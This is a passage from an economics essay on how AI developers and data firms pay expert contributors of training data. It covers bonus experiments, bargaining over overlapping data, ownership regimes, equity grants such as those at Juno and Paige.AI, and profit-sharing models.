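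This is strong evidence that pay can change both how hard people work and who stays, and it also shows how much checking a piece rate needs. A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon, and Safelite's computers recorded who had installed it. That installer had to buy the replacement glass and fit it unpaid before taking any more paid jobs. Under another system, Safelite gave the unpaid repair to a randomly chosen colleague in the same shop, who knew which installer was at fault.

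Errors in a rubric are harder to notice and trace. If a doctor forgets to penalise an answer that overlooks a drug interaction, the mistake might show up a year later as slightly worse advice from a model trained on thousands of rubrics, and nobody would know who made it. Lazear himself warned that piecework may suit managerial and professional jobs less well.

### Bonuses for finding typos

Online crowd work is closer to data work, though the tasks are simpler than a lawyer's or a doctor's. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, hired 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk to each proofread an article of 500 to 700 words. The researchers had secretly planted 20 typos in each article, so they could measure quality exactly.

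All the workers had accepted the job for 50 cents. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three bonus schemes: no bonus, an extra $1 for everyone, or an extra $1 for those who found at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Half of the workers in each scheme also learned that they would definitely be paid if they found just one typo, and there was always one in the first few lines.

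Among workers without this guarantee, the performance bonus and the unconditional $1 each led people to find an average of 1.3 more typos than people who were offered no bonus. The performance bonus was cheaper because the researchers didn't have to pay it to everyone. Both bonuses tripled the pay of the workers who received them, but the extra typos found amounted to less than 7% of the planted errors.

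Guaranteeing payment to anyone who found one typo made people's work worse. Workers who knew about the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those who didn't when there was no bonus, and 1.3 fewer when everyone got the extra dollar. Ho and colleagues think workers normally put in some effort because they expect the buyer to reject sloppy work. On Mechanical Turk, a worker whose work is rejected loses the payment, and the rejection damages their reputation. Telling people that one typo was enough may also have suggested that the researchers did not want more.

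The two gains from bonuses had p-values of 0.042 and 0.036 in one-sided tests, which check for a change in only one direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double these values, putting both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The statistical evidence that the guarantee did damage is stronger, at least among workers offered no bonus.

Earlier, Mason and Watts (2009) had paid online workers different amounts. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, the better-paid workers did more tasks but did not do them any better. When asked afterwards what fair pay would have been, workers named more than they had received, and the figure rose with their actual pay, so those on higher rates may not have felt any better rewarded. After Watts presented this research, The Penn Gazette reported that he was sceptical that big money ensures good work.

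Ho and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of what workers knew about how much effort was enough. Mason and Watts gave their workers extra instructions, which may have made this clear. The proofreaders had to guess, and a larger payment gave them more reason to do extra work to be safe. If so, a data firm that issues detailed quality standards might gain little from a higher fee, because contributors already know what is required.

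In further experiments, Ho and colleagues found that a bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice, while the exact quality threshold for earning it mattered much less. They also cite an experiment in which Gneezy and Rustichini gave college students 50 questions from IQ tests. A large enough payment for correct answers improved the students' results, but a very small one made them worse than no payment at all. A royalty of a few cents could likewise lead a surgeon who had been happy to help to do worse work.

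Even a generous bonus works only if more effort can improve the result. Ho and colleagues compared four tasks and found that bonuses helped on the ones where people who spent longer did better work. Camerer and Hogarth reached a similar conclusion from 74 papers on laboratory experiments. More effort can improve a contract review, for example, because the reviewer can check every citation. But a general practitioner who has never come across a rare metabolic disease is unlikely to include it in the rubric, even for a bonus.

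### Rubrics are harder to check than typos

Data firms already tie pay to quality to some extent, by rejecting poor work or offering bonuses to top performers. The proofreading experiment suggests that the possibility of rejection improves work, but only up to the standard that a reviewer will enforce. An expert who receives $2,000 for a task earns $100 an hour by spending 20 hours on it and $200 an hour by spending ten, if the reviewer would accept either version.

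Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but also the incentive to finish quickly, so the firm has to monitor how people spend their time, as Mercor does with software. A recording can show that a tax lawyer spent four hours with the right statute open, but not whether the lawyer left out the one exception that clients pay to learn about.

Reviewers have a similar difficulty. A review like the one Mercor used for its benchmark should catch vague criteria and wrong sums, but missing know-how is harder to spot because only a reviewer who has it would notice the gap. A developer could hire a better expert to check the first one's work, but the best-qualified reviewers are also the most expensive, and their work may be training AI to replace them too.

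*Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) models a worker who decides how much to invest in training an AI version of themselves. The worker deliberately accepts lower quality and harder work to keep bargaining power over wages. The incentive to train the AI well is strongest for tasks whose output is easy to verify but hard to edit. Even then, the worker holds something back when the stakes are low, because of the risk of displacement. By this reasoning, developers should get good data most easily for tasks like programming, where a computer can check the answer. They should have more trouble with tasks like advising a grieving family, where they most need an expert's judgement.

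Employers can pay for quality without knowing the right answer by comparing workers' answers with each other. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting how other workers would answer. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), that scheme and another that punished disagreement each added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. Purely social or psychological incentives had no measurable effect.

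That is a gain of up to about a quarter, which is large for a change in payment rules. But these were non-experts answering questions that most people could get roughly right. If nine doctors miss a rare disease and the tenth spots it, a scheme that punishes disagreement takes money from the tenth doctor, even though that doctor's answer is the newest and most valuable contribution. The developer probably already has plenty of data on what the other nine know.

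AI tools make good work more expensive to encourage. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a job in which AI reduces the effort needed for all work, but reduces it most for work that is merely satisfactory. Suppose a careful rubric takes five hours to write and a passable one takes three. If a chatbot cuts these times to four hours and half an hour, the careful rubric takes three and a half extra hours instead of two. The bonus for careful work then has to rise by 75% to have the same effect, even though both rubrics take less time to write.

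This is especially awkward for a data firm because the passable version may consist largely of pasted AI output, so the developer pays a specialist's rate for material it could have generated itself. Handshake's refusal to pay for work it attributes to a language model is a bit like Safelite's unpaid repairs. But Safelite could see the broken glass, while Handshake has to infer from a document, and perhaps some notes, whether a person wrote it, and a mistaken judgement would leave an honest expert unpaid.

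### Promises of later payment

Money can get experts to apply, put in the hours, and take the kind of care that a reviewer can recognise. It is much less effective at getting them to volunteer an exception that nobody knows to ask about. A reward based on how well the trained system performs seems to give them a reason to include the exception, because the reward would depend on what the AI had learned instead of on how their rubric looked to a reviewer.

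The reward would have to be large, though, and the expert would have to believe in it. Suppose the worker in the Gans and Landry example thinks they have only a one-in-four chance of receiving the $16,000 completion bonus. The promise is then worth $4,000 to them. The firm still has to provide a rent of $19,000 to prevent shirking, and the worker still does better by obstructing. To make the bonus worth $16,000 to the worker, the firm would have to promise $64,000, and it would then gain four times as much by denying that the worker had earned it.

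## Why experts who sell alone are paid little

Few buyers promise experts any later payment, and an expert who bargains alone has little power to demand one. Doctors and lawyers can charge high fees for their time, but buyers can reuse the data they buy and can often get similar data from another expert, which limits what each expert can charge for it.

### Reuse and overlap

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) points out that many firms can use the same medical records at once, while a surgeon can spend an hour on only one patient. A developer that buys a rubric can keep using it, so its author has nothing left to withhold after the sale. Employees can end up in the same position when they leave a job. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes how their judgement gets mixed with client files and other company data in the employer's AI system, which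 makes it hard to remove.

Reusable data becomes cheap when it is also substitutable, meaning that contributions are so alike that the buyer loses little if any one of them is missing. The owner of a hit song can charge for every use because no other song is quite the same. Most expert data has closer substitutes. Two tax lawyers who write rubrics about the same kind of merger will list many of the same criteria, so the second rubric teaches the model less than the first.

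People who sell their personal data face a similar problem. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models people whose data also reveals information about others. Once other people's data has revealed information about someone, that person has less reason to protect their own, so prices fall and people share too much. In the model, competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

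According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, most individual creators have too little material to meet AI developers' minimum deal size. Buyers also can't judge data without examining it, and once they have examined it, they can copy it.

### Three doctors and one developer

Suppose three doctors each own a set of case notes that a developer wants. Any one set is worth 60 to the developer, any two are worth 90, and all three are worth 100. Each doctor negotiates separately and is paid half of what their notes add. If one doctor refused to sell, the developer would still have two sets worth 90, so each set adds 10 and sells for 5. The three doctors receive 15 in all, and the developer keeps 85.

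If the doctors sell only as a group, the developer gets nothing unless it reaches a deal with all of them. Their notes then add 100, and the doctors receive half of that, or 50.

| Who sells | Value to developer | Payment per doctor | Total payment | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Two, separately | 90 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Three, separately | 100 | 5 | 15 | 85 |
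| Three, jointly | 100 | 16.7 | 50 | 50 |

Adding the third doctor makes the collection more valuable but halves the doctors' total earnings. Selling is still the sensible choice for each doctor, because once the other two have sold, a doctor who refuses gets nothing instead of 5.

A group gets much less if it leaves people out. If two doctors bargain together and the third sells alone, the pair's notes add 40 to the 60 that the developer could get from the third doctor's notes alone. The pair receives 20 and the third doctor receives 5, a total of 25.

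These doctors already have their notes, so they lose nothing by selling them cheaply. A lawyer who writes a new rubric gives up other paid work and won't accept less than that work would pay. So an attorney can charge an AI developer $400 an hour and still receive only a small part of the data's value. The average premium of 15 to 25% on micro1 also looks more like payment for professionals' time than a share of a product's earnings.

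### Four ways to own the record of a job

Cullen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an employer and its staff. In the first of their model's two periods, the employer records people at work and trains an AI system on the recordings. In the second, everyone renegotiates their pay, and the employer can use the AI in any position it leaves empty. The employer can't write a contract that demands particular know-how because it doesn't yet know what its workers know. Workers can withhold know-how, though hiding it may take effort.

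Each worker bargains separately and gets a fixed share of what the employer gains from reaching a deal with them. Suppose that share is half, and three identical workers each produce 100. Recordings of any one of them are enough to train the AI fully. In a position with no worker, a weak AI would produce 40 and a strong one 120. If nobody withholds anything, each worker's pay in the second period is as follows:

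| Regime | Pay with weak AI | Pay with strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employer owns the data | 30 | 0 |
| Ban on collecting data | 50 | 50 |
| Each worker owns their own data | 30 | 0 |
| Workers own the data collectively | 50 | 60 |

When the employer owns the data, hiring a worker instead of using the weak AI adds only 60, and the worker's half is 30. With the strong AI, hiring adds nothing. Pay can fall to zero because workers in the model have no other job to go to, but real workers would leave well before that.

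Workers who see this coming have a reason to hide their expertise in the first period. In the extreme case where hiding is free and the AI never outperforms a worker, everyone hides everything. First-period output falls to nothing and the employer gets no AI. Both sides would have been better off if the employer had made a binding promise not to train AI on its staff's work. But in the table's example, hiding achieves nothing, because one colleague's recordings are enough to train the AI.

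A ban on collecting data brings pay back to 50, but the employer loses the extra 20 per position that the strong AI would have produced.

With individual ownership, a worker who refuses a deal takes their data with them. Workers no longer have a reason to withhold good data, because better data can only raise the price its owner gets. But when colleagues' data is just as good, the employer loses nothing if one worker withdraws theirs, so pay is no higher than when the employer owns all the data. Cullen and colleagues prove that with at least three identical workers and perfectly substitutable data, individual ownership leaves every worker worse off than if the AI did not exist. This holds even if workers have all the bargaining power, because there is so little to bargain over.

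Jones and Tonetti are more favourable to individual rights. They find that consumers who own their data can bring its use close to the best possible level. This is compatible with the model of Cullen and colleagues, in which individual ownership also leads to full use of the data, but most of the gains can go to the employer.

Under collective ownership, the employer would lose all its workers and all their data if negotiations failed. The workers therefore get half of the output, or 50 each with the weak AI and 60 with the strong one. They earn no more with the weak AI than under a ban because it does the job worse than they do and adds no output to share.

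Workers prefer individual ownership. Among those in the 2025 survey who had watched the video about AI training, about 70% favoured it according to the paper's text, or 64% according to its chart. In the chart, 46% supported collective ownership and 46% supported a ban. Collective ownership also had the most opponents, at 17%. These preferences were not very strong, since 69% would not have taken a pay cut to get a policy they liked.

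### What the model leaves out

In the model, the firm's total output is the sum of what each position produces. Without AI, a worker therefore gets 50 whether they bargain alone or through a union, so all of the union's advantage in the table comes from controlling the data.

In many workplaces, how much one worker adds depends on the others. If an operation can't go ahead without the anaesthetist, one anaesthetist can stop far more than their own work by refusing to work, and may do well bargaining alone. In a call centre where the tenth operator adds less than the first, operators who bargain separately are paid badly even without AI, and a union would raise their wages. Comparing the regimes in either workplace would mix up the effect of owning data with the effect of ordinary union power.

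Experts earn more by bargaining jointly only if their contributions overlap. If each doctor's notes added 33.3 regardless of what the others sold, the three would get 50 in total whether they bargained separately or together.

In the model, the workers' group tries to maximise its members' combined income, and the members don't disagree about how to split it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because data from highly skilled workers can be worth much more than data from others.

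In the model, sharing know-how takes no effort and hiding it may take some, so the group can divide its income equally without giving anyone a reason to contribute less. That assumption fits employees whose work the firm records anyway, but not a contractor who must spend 20 hours on a rubric. If 1,000 contractors split their income equally, each keeps a thousandth of what their own extra care earns.

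The group can also withdraw its data in the second period. Contributors to Claru have irrevocably assigned their rights, so they could not withdraw their data and would have to agree on joint terms before doing the work.

### When one expert can hold out

Contributions are complements when each is worth more alongside the others. Suppose a developer is building a system to look after heart-failure patients at home and needs data from a cardiologist, a pharmacist and a nurse. Any one contribution is worth 10, any two are worth 30, and all three are worth 100. Each expert adds 70 to what the other two provide and can ask for half of that, 35. Their prices would total 105, so the developer would lose 5 and should walk away. If the experts instead sold together for a total of 50, they would be asking for less, but the developer would have reason to buy.

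Usually some contributions overlap and others don't. Suppose two general practitioners have similar data and a specialist knows a disease that neither of them has treated. Data from the two general practitioners is worth 60, data from one of them and the specialist is worth 90, and data from all three is worth 100. If everyone sells alone, the specialist gets 20 and the general practitioners get 5 each. If they sold as a group and split the 50 they received equally, each would get 16.7, so the specialist would be worse off than selling alone. The general practitioners could offer the specialist 24 and keep 13 each, which is more than twice what they would earn alone.

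In the model of Cullen and colleagues, a worker with crucial data could also be better off when the employer owns the data, at least if nobody can withhold data. The employer might pay that worker enough in the first period to make up for the later fall in wages, because the worker's data raises output in many other positions.

Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, expect something similar across whole fields of work. If an AI system is only as useful as its weakest area, experts in that area are especially valuable and can earn a lasting premium, provided few other people are qualified. Data on immigration law, for example, may be essential to a legal AI system, but if hundreds of immigration lawyers can supply it, they still compete with one another and no single lawyer can hold out for higher pay.

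### How long the income lasts

*No Last Mile* mainly argues that developers will never finish buying expert data, because expertise goes out of date. A new tax law can make last year's rubric wrong. New software can break a test, and customers can start asking questions nobody foresaw. People have to keep producing data just to stop AI systems from getting worse.

In the model, a fraction d of AI capability goes out of date each year, and only human data work can replace it. Workers move between data work and other jobs until both pay the same. In the long run, the share of labour in data work settles at

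gd / (gd + (1 − a)(r + d))

where g measures how strongly output responds to AI capability, a is capital's share in production and r is the discount rate. If 15% of capability goes out of date each year, a 1% rise in capability adds 0.05% to output, capital's share is 35% and the discount rate is 4%, the formula gives 5.7%.

Ansari and colleagues put the long-run share at 5–7%. They chose plausible ranges for the four numbers and calculated the share for 200,000 random combinations. The average was 5.85%, with a tenth of the results below 3.1% and a tenth above 8.5%. They call their assumptions conservative, but they did not use data to estimate d and g, the two numbers that matter most.

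Ansari and Esposito also work for a company with an interest in the result. The paper's publication page lists Ansari as the founder and chief executive of the data firm micro1 and Esposito as its chief economist. Their two coauthors are at UC Berkeley and Harvard.

The conclusion that demand never ends follows almost directly from the paper's assumptions that capability always decays and that only people can restore it. If AI could do part of the upkeep, the share of people doing this work could be much smaller. The paper also counts auditing and handling exceptions as data work, so some of the 5–7% could be employees in fairly ordinary jobs who never sell anything to a data firm.

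Even if the forecast is right, experts would get continued work rather than a share of AI's earnings, because data workers in the basic model earn the same wage as everyone else. Experts would also struggle to live off old contributions, because these lose value quickly. A rubric that loses 15% of its value each year is worth half as much after a little over four years. At 25%, the top of the range that Ansari and colleagues consider, that takes less than two and a half years.

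Language models can already write some of the rubrics that experts write. In *RubricArmor* (2026), models wrote rubrics for 2,000 user queries, and training on these rubrics improved three other models' scores on two general benchmarks. *RUBAS* (2026) compared rubrics for the safety of AI agents with versions that people had revised. The revised versions were generally stricter, but the scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were about as close to theirs as the scores from its repeated attempts were to one another.

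Developers can also use work experts have already published. The method in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compares expert writing with a model's attempts, generates criteria that separate the two, and trains the model to meet them. It produced large gains in academic writing, fiction and Wikipedia articles without anyone writing criteria by hand, although the criteria did not fully capture what makes expert writing good. The method still depends on experts, but any payment would go to whoever owns their published work.

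Medicine looks harder to automate. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics missed detailed clinical criteria that human authors had included. But the comparison measured similarity to human rubrics, and a different rubric might grade answers equally well. Models also wrote rubrics closer to the human ones when given human rubrics for similar questions. Doctors who sell rubrics now may therefore be helping models write rubrics that other doctors would have sold later.

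Demand is still growing quickly. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that micro1's annualised revenue rose from $125 million at the end of 2025 to $1 billion in October 2026. This growth fits permanent demand, but also developers rushing to build up a stock of data they won't need to buy again.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 29 benchmarks that cover only 924 of 18,797 work tasks. This suggests that plenty of data is left to collect, but the paper counts only public benchmarks that AI has not yet mastered. Developers may have private data on many of the other tasks, and AI may already do some of them well.

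Mercor is preparing for a business that depends less on contractors' hours. In July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, which designs simulated software environments where AI can learn by attempting tasks, with less need for human feedback. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic") (茄子, 2026), which summarises a report in The Information. That would cut contractors' share of its revenue from about two-thirds to at most 44%.

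## Equity stakes

If Mercor's margin rises as much as it expects, the gain will go to its shareholders. Contractors could get some of it back by owning shares. Nobody would have to work out what each rubric had earned, because a shareholder owns a fraction of the whole company. The value of that fraction depends on which company issues the shares and on their terms.

### What a contributor would own

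The issuer of the shares could be the AI developer, the data firm, or a new company set up to build one product from one dataset.

Shares in a developer work a little like insurance for an expert who fears replacement, because they should gain value if the developer's system takes over the expert's work. The protection depends on which company issued the shares. A translator with shares in one developer might lose work to a competitor's system and gain little from the shares. A data firm earns money only while developers still need experts, so its shares could fall just as the experts lose their fees. The value of shares in a single-purpose company depends most directly on the contributed data, but also on the success of a single product.

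Shares that companies grant usually vest, meaning the holder earns them gradually by continuing to work for the company, often over four years. If the shares vested evenly over four years, a contractor whose project ended after three weeks would keep about 1.4% of the grant.

The holder's fraction is also diluted, meaning it shrinks, whenever the company sells new shares to investors. *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) puts the median share of a software company that investors bought at 18% in both the seed round and series A, 12% in series B, just under 10% in series C and 8% in series D. Someone who held 5% before the seed round would have about 2.5% after series D. The smaller stake could still be worth far more, since the median valuation rose from $24 million in seed rounds to $789 million in series D, but many startups never reach series D.

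When someone buys the company, investors often have the right to take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. Suppose investors paid $60 million for half of a company that later sells for $80 million. They can take $60 million instead of half the sale price, which leaves $20 million for everyone else. A contributor with 5% of all shares then gets $2 million instead of $4 million, and gets nothing if the company sells for $60 million or less. Such preferences were near multi-year lows in early 2026, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), but a contributor still needs to read the investors' terms to know what a stake is worth.

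Share grants can create a tax problem even if the company does well. In the United States, contractors generally owe income tax on shares when they vest, so an expert could owe thousands of dollars on shares in a private company and be unable to sell any to pay the bill.

### Why US firms rarely pay contractors in shares

A US company normally has to register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells them, and shares given in return for work count as sold. Private companies usually rely on an exemption called Rule 701. According to eCFR's *Exemption for offers and sales of securities*, the rule covers employees, directors, and consultants or advisers who are individuals and provide genuine services to the company or its corporate group.

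The consultants' provision fits data work badly. A doctor who writes rubrics through Mercor provides services to Mercor, not to the developer that buys the rubrics, so the developer would probably need another exemption to give the doctor shares. A guild or cooperative could not use the provision to take shares for its members, because the provision covers only individuals.

Even the data firm may not be able to use the rule for its own contractors. The SEC (2020) said that companies running online marketplaces could not use it to pay the people who found work there. The agency proposed a five-year trial that would have let them do so, with shares limited to 15% of a worker's pay over a year and $75,000 over three years. The trial would not have let workers bargain individually over the terms or choose cash instead. NAPA, a trade association for retirement-plan advisers, reported that two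 commissioners objected to an exemption for internet platforms alone.

The rule still had no such provision in August 2026. A bill to widen the exemption went to committee in 2023 but has not become law, according to The Lobby News' *Gig Worker Equity Compensation Act* (2023). Experts at data firms may have a better claim than Uber drivers to count as consultants, because the firm buys their work and resells it, whereas a driver serves the passenger directly.

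If they do count, the rule allows a fairly large grant, since a company can issue up to 15% of a class of its shares in any 12 months. If it issues more than $10 million in that period, it has to give recipients its financial statements and an account of the risks. Split among 30,000 contractors, $10 million is about $333 each. Above that amount, even a firm that doesn't tell contractors who its clients are would have to show every contractor its accounts. If it doesn't provide these disclosures in time, it loses the exemption for every grant in those 12 months, as DLA Piper's *SEC issues new and revised guidance related to Rule 701* (2026) explains.

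A large private company must also start reporting like a public one once it has 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests for experienced or wealthy investors. According to Cooley GO's *What is the 500 stockholder rule?*, people who received shares under an employee compensation plan generally don't count towards these limits. A firm could therefore grant shares to thousands of experts under US law, but it would need to be confident that they qualify as consultants.

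### Less than two cents for better work

Suppose 30,000 experts share 5% of a firm equally, and one of them takes extra care that adds $10,000 to the firm's value. The group's stake rises by $500, and the careful expert's share rises by 1.7 cents. At Mercor's average rate of $86 an hour, an extra hour of unpaid care would have to add about $52 million to the firm's value for the expert's gain to match an hour's pay.

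The stake could still be valuable. At Mercor's $20 billion valuation, 5% is worth $1 billion, or about $33,000 for each of 30,000 experts. That might well persuade a reluctant specialist to sign up. But when equity is shared this widely, each expert gets almost the same amount whether they work carefully or carelessly, so it does much more to encourage participation than effort.

A firm could give more shares to people who do better work, but that would be an ordinary quality bonus paid in shares instead of cash, and it still wouldn't reward know-how that reviewers failed to recognise.

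Specialists have a stronger incentive to work carefully when they share equity in a small group. If ten specialists equally split a 20% stake in a single-purpose company, one whose careful work adds $10,000 to the company's value gains $200. That is still only 2% of the added value, but the ten also know one another and can see who is making little effort.

This last point may explain why employee ownership works better in practice than the arithmetic predicts. IZA World of Labor's *Does employee ownership improve performance?* reviews more than 100 studies and concludes that workers often monitor each other and return favours instead of free-riding. It also warns that researchers have struggled to establish whether ownership causes better performance.

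The average link between employee ownership and firm performance is small. O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé (2016), in *Employee ownership and firm performance*, combined 102 samples covering 56,984 firms and found a correlation of 0.04 between the two, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in firms' performance.

*Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity* (Kurtulus, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026), a newer US study, reports a larger figure. Adopting an employee stock ownership plan, a retirement plan that holds the employer's shares, was associated with a 5.6 to 6.7% rise in productivity, even after controlling for management practices. The data cover roughly 44,000 manufacturing workplaces, according to Optio's *Employee Ownership Lifts Productivity 5.6 to 6.7%, New Census Study Finds* (2026).

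Kurtulus and colleagues also found that an extra $100,000 of plan assets per employee was associated with about 26% higher productivity. That figure is harder to interpret because a more productive company's shares are worth more, so high productivity could be causing the large stakes.

*Is Profit Sharing Productive?* combines 355 estimates from 56 studies and finds a positive link, on average, between profit sharing and productivity. The link is stronger where more workers belong to unions and where employees take part in decisions. Rutgers' *Can Employee Ownership Strengthen Business Performance?* similarly finds that employee shares have a modest or unclear effect on their own, and a larger one where workers have a real say and good information.

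Data contractors on a short, confidential project with hundreds of strangers can't see a colleague slacking and may never get the chance to return a favour. Factory workers who own shares also have reason to hope that higher productivity will protect their jobs, while experts who train an AI system well may be shortening theirs. I expect shares to have a smaller effect on a typical rubric-writer's effort than on the average employee's, where the effect is already small.

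### Shares for drivers and actors

Juno, a ride-hailing company that launched in New York in 2016, offered shares to contractors who expected machines to replace them. At a recruitment meeting described in Quartz's *A “driver-friendly” Uber competitor is nickel-and-diming its drivers*, a Juno employee told drivers that Uber would drop them once it had driverless cars. She said drivers with Juno stock would keep making money after they stopped driving.

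Juno offered new drivers a choice of about $100 in cash or the chance to begin accumulating stock, according to Bloomberg's *Juno Sold Itself as the Anti-Uber. That Didn't Last Long* (2017). Juno said it had set aside half of its initial stock for drivers. To receive the stock, a driver had to work at least 120 hours a month in 24 of 30 consecutive months. The contract made drivers responsible for any tax on the stock and gave them nothing if a government body ruled the plan illegal.

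In April 2017, about a year after the launch, a competitor, Gett, bought Juno for $200 million. Nobody had driven long enough for any stock to vest, and Juno cancelled the plan. Juno offered one driver, Steven Savader, $107 for his 6,035 stock units, which were worth about $1,200 at the 20 cents each that Juno had advertised. Bloomberg calculated that paying $250 to each of the roughly 12,000 active drivers would have taken about 1.5% of the sale price. Three drivers later brought a proposed class action, according to *Lawsuit Says Uber Rival Juno Fleeced Drivers with 'Worthless' Equity Shares*.

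The shares attracted some drivers. Savader called them a big incentive and said drivers had hoped for "a piece of the action" when driverless cars arrived. But Juno also charged drivers a lower commission than Uber did, so we can't tell from its growth how many joined for the stock. Another driver said he had signed without reading anything because he needed the money. After the sale, Savader thought drivers would do better to form a union.

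Other platforms have made more cautious offers. When Uber and Lyft went public, they gave some long-serving drivers cash and the chance to buy shares, according to Axios' *SEC proposes rules for giving gig workers equity* (2020). These offers rewarded past work. Airbnb put 9.2 million shares into an endowment to fund programmes for its hosts, so individual hosts owned none of the shares.

The closest example in AI comes from Synthesia, which makes videos with avatars, digital presenters based on real actors. Actors normally receive a flat fee for a three-year license to their likeness. In March 2025 the company set up a $1 million pool of share options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price (Voica, 2025, *Synthesia launches talent experience program*). Only actors whose avatars had proved popular or appeared in the company's marketing could receive the options, which vest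 monthly for up to four years.

Synthesia can count how often customers choose each avatar, so it can give shares to the actors who bring in business. A data firm has no such count for rubrics. Sarraf reported in The Information's *Flavrs Cooks Up Creator Equity Fund* that Flavrs, a cooking app, bases its equity grants to food influencers partly on how much they post and how quickly they join. A data firm that used similar criteria would get more rubrics sooner, but they would not necessarily be better.

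These accounts give the terms of each scheme but don't compare the work of people who got shares with the work of those who didn't, so they provide no evidence that a stake improves data quality. They do support the claim that a stake appeals to at least some people who expect automation to take their jobs.

### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige.AI

Paige.AI was a single-purpose company built on data from experts, whose employer held the stake. Three insiders at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, founded it to develop AI that detects cancer in images of tissue. The company launched publicly in February 2018 with $25 million from investors and exclusive access to the hospital's archive of 25 million slides, along with decades of its pathologists' diagnoses, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The New York Times.

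The hospital received about 9% of the company in return. The founders also held shares. They were David Klimstra, who chaired the pathology department; Thomas Fuchs, who ran one of its laboratories; and Norman Selby, a member of the hospital board's executive committee. Three other board members invested.

Staff pathologists objected that the founders had received shares in a company that relied on work the department had built up over 60 years. Some said they had learned of the deal online, after the announcement. They also asked whether patients had agreed to this use of their tissue images. Marc Rosenblum, a former chairman of the department, said he wasn't seeking money but complained that the leadership had not been open about the company and that the pathologists were "not sufficiently credited" for their intellectual contribution.

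Hospital officials said the technology was expensive and that board members had invested only after attempts to interest outsiders had failed. They acknowledged that they had not commissioned an independent valuation of the archive or invited competing bids. The chief operating officer conceded that the hospital could have communicated better. After the reporters began asking questions, Klimstra said he would give up his stake.

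Memorial Sloan Kettering replied publicly that the slides stayed at the hospital and that Paige received only images and diagnostic data, without patients' identities. It said staff who invented or contributed to the licensed intellectual property could share in the proceeds. The pathology department would get research funding, and any revenue from the hospital's shares would go back into research, with "special consideration" for pathology.

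This reply left unclear who counts as a contributor of intellectual property. The hospital traced the project to a faculty member who had invented new algorithms, and such a person clearly counts. It is much less clear whether a pathologist who had spent 30 years diagnosing the slides would. Research money might help that pathologist's department, but it wouldn't make up for the pathologist's lost income if the AI later reduced demand for pathologists.

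Tempus, a medical technology company, bought Paige in August 2025 for $81.25 million, mostly in its own shares. Tempus (2025) said Paige had built a dataset of almost seven million digitised slides through its relationship with the hospital. Fierce Healthcare's *Tempus claims AI pathology developer Paige in $81M deal* described the dataset as one of the main attractions.

If the hospital still owned 9% and every shareholder was paid in proportion, its stake fetched at most about $7.3 million, or roughly a dollar per digitised slide. If the investors had the right to recover their first $25 million and then share in the rest, 9% would have brought $5.1 million, and any later fundraising would have reduced it further. Fierce Healthcare also counts a cloud-computing bill that Tempus took over as part of the $81.25 million. If so, the shareholders received less than the full price.

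Neither company announcements nor press reports say what the hospital received or whether any pathologist was paid. In its statement, the hospital promised most pathologists only an indirect benefit, through research.

The dispute suggests that an employer's stake can lack legitimacy even when the employer is a charity that plans to spend the money on research. The pathologists complained about who got shares, who was told and who got credit, as well as about money, so a larger stake for the hospital would have answered few of their complaints. Journalists reported the views of the people who objected, but nobody surveyed the department to find out how many colleagues agreed.

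### Giving every worker a share

Even a generous grant to contributors leaves out colleagues who never trained the system but lose work to it. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) examine whether a broader scheme, in which companies share profits with their workers in general, would stop companies from automating too much.

In one model, workers are also customers. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the wages it saves. The worker then spends less, but the company's competitors lose most of those sales. Each company therefore automates more than is best for the companies as a group, and both owners and workers end up worse off.

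When workers receive a share of profits, some of the money comes back as spending. Each company then feels more of the damage that its own automation does to demand, and automates a little less. The share of tasks that it automates is

(s − ℓ/M) / k, where M = N − λε(N − 1).

Here s is the saving from automating a task, ℓ is the spending the industry loses as a result, and k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. N is the number of companies, λ is the fraction of their income that workers spend in the industry, and ε is the workers' share of profits. The level of automation that would be best for the companies jointly is (s − ℓ)/k.

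Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with an example of seven companies in which s is 0.7, ℓ is 0.35, k is 1 and λ is 0.5. Without profit-sharing, the formula gives 65% of tasks automated, whereas the joint optimum is 35%. Giving workers 5% of profits lowers the figure to 64.9%. Giving them all the profits lowers it only to about 61%, because workers spend half of the money elsewhere.

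No company in the model would share profits voluntarily. With these numbers, a company would get back about seven cents in extra sales for each dollar it gave away. But the model leaves out the possibility that a stake attracts better contributors or discourages experts from holding back, which are the main reasons an AI developer might offer one.

Of the policies examined, only a tax on each automated task removes the excess completely. Worker equity could still be worth having as a way to divide the gains, but lawmakers would have to require it and extend it well beyond the people who wrote the rubrics.

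## Royalties and revenue shares

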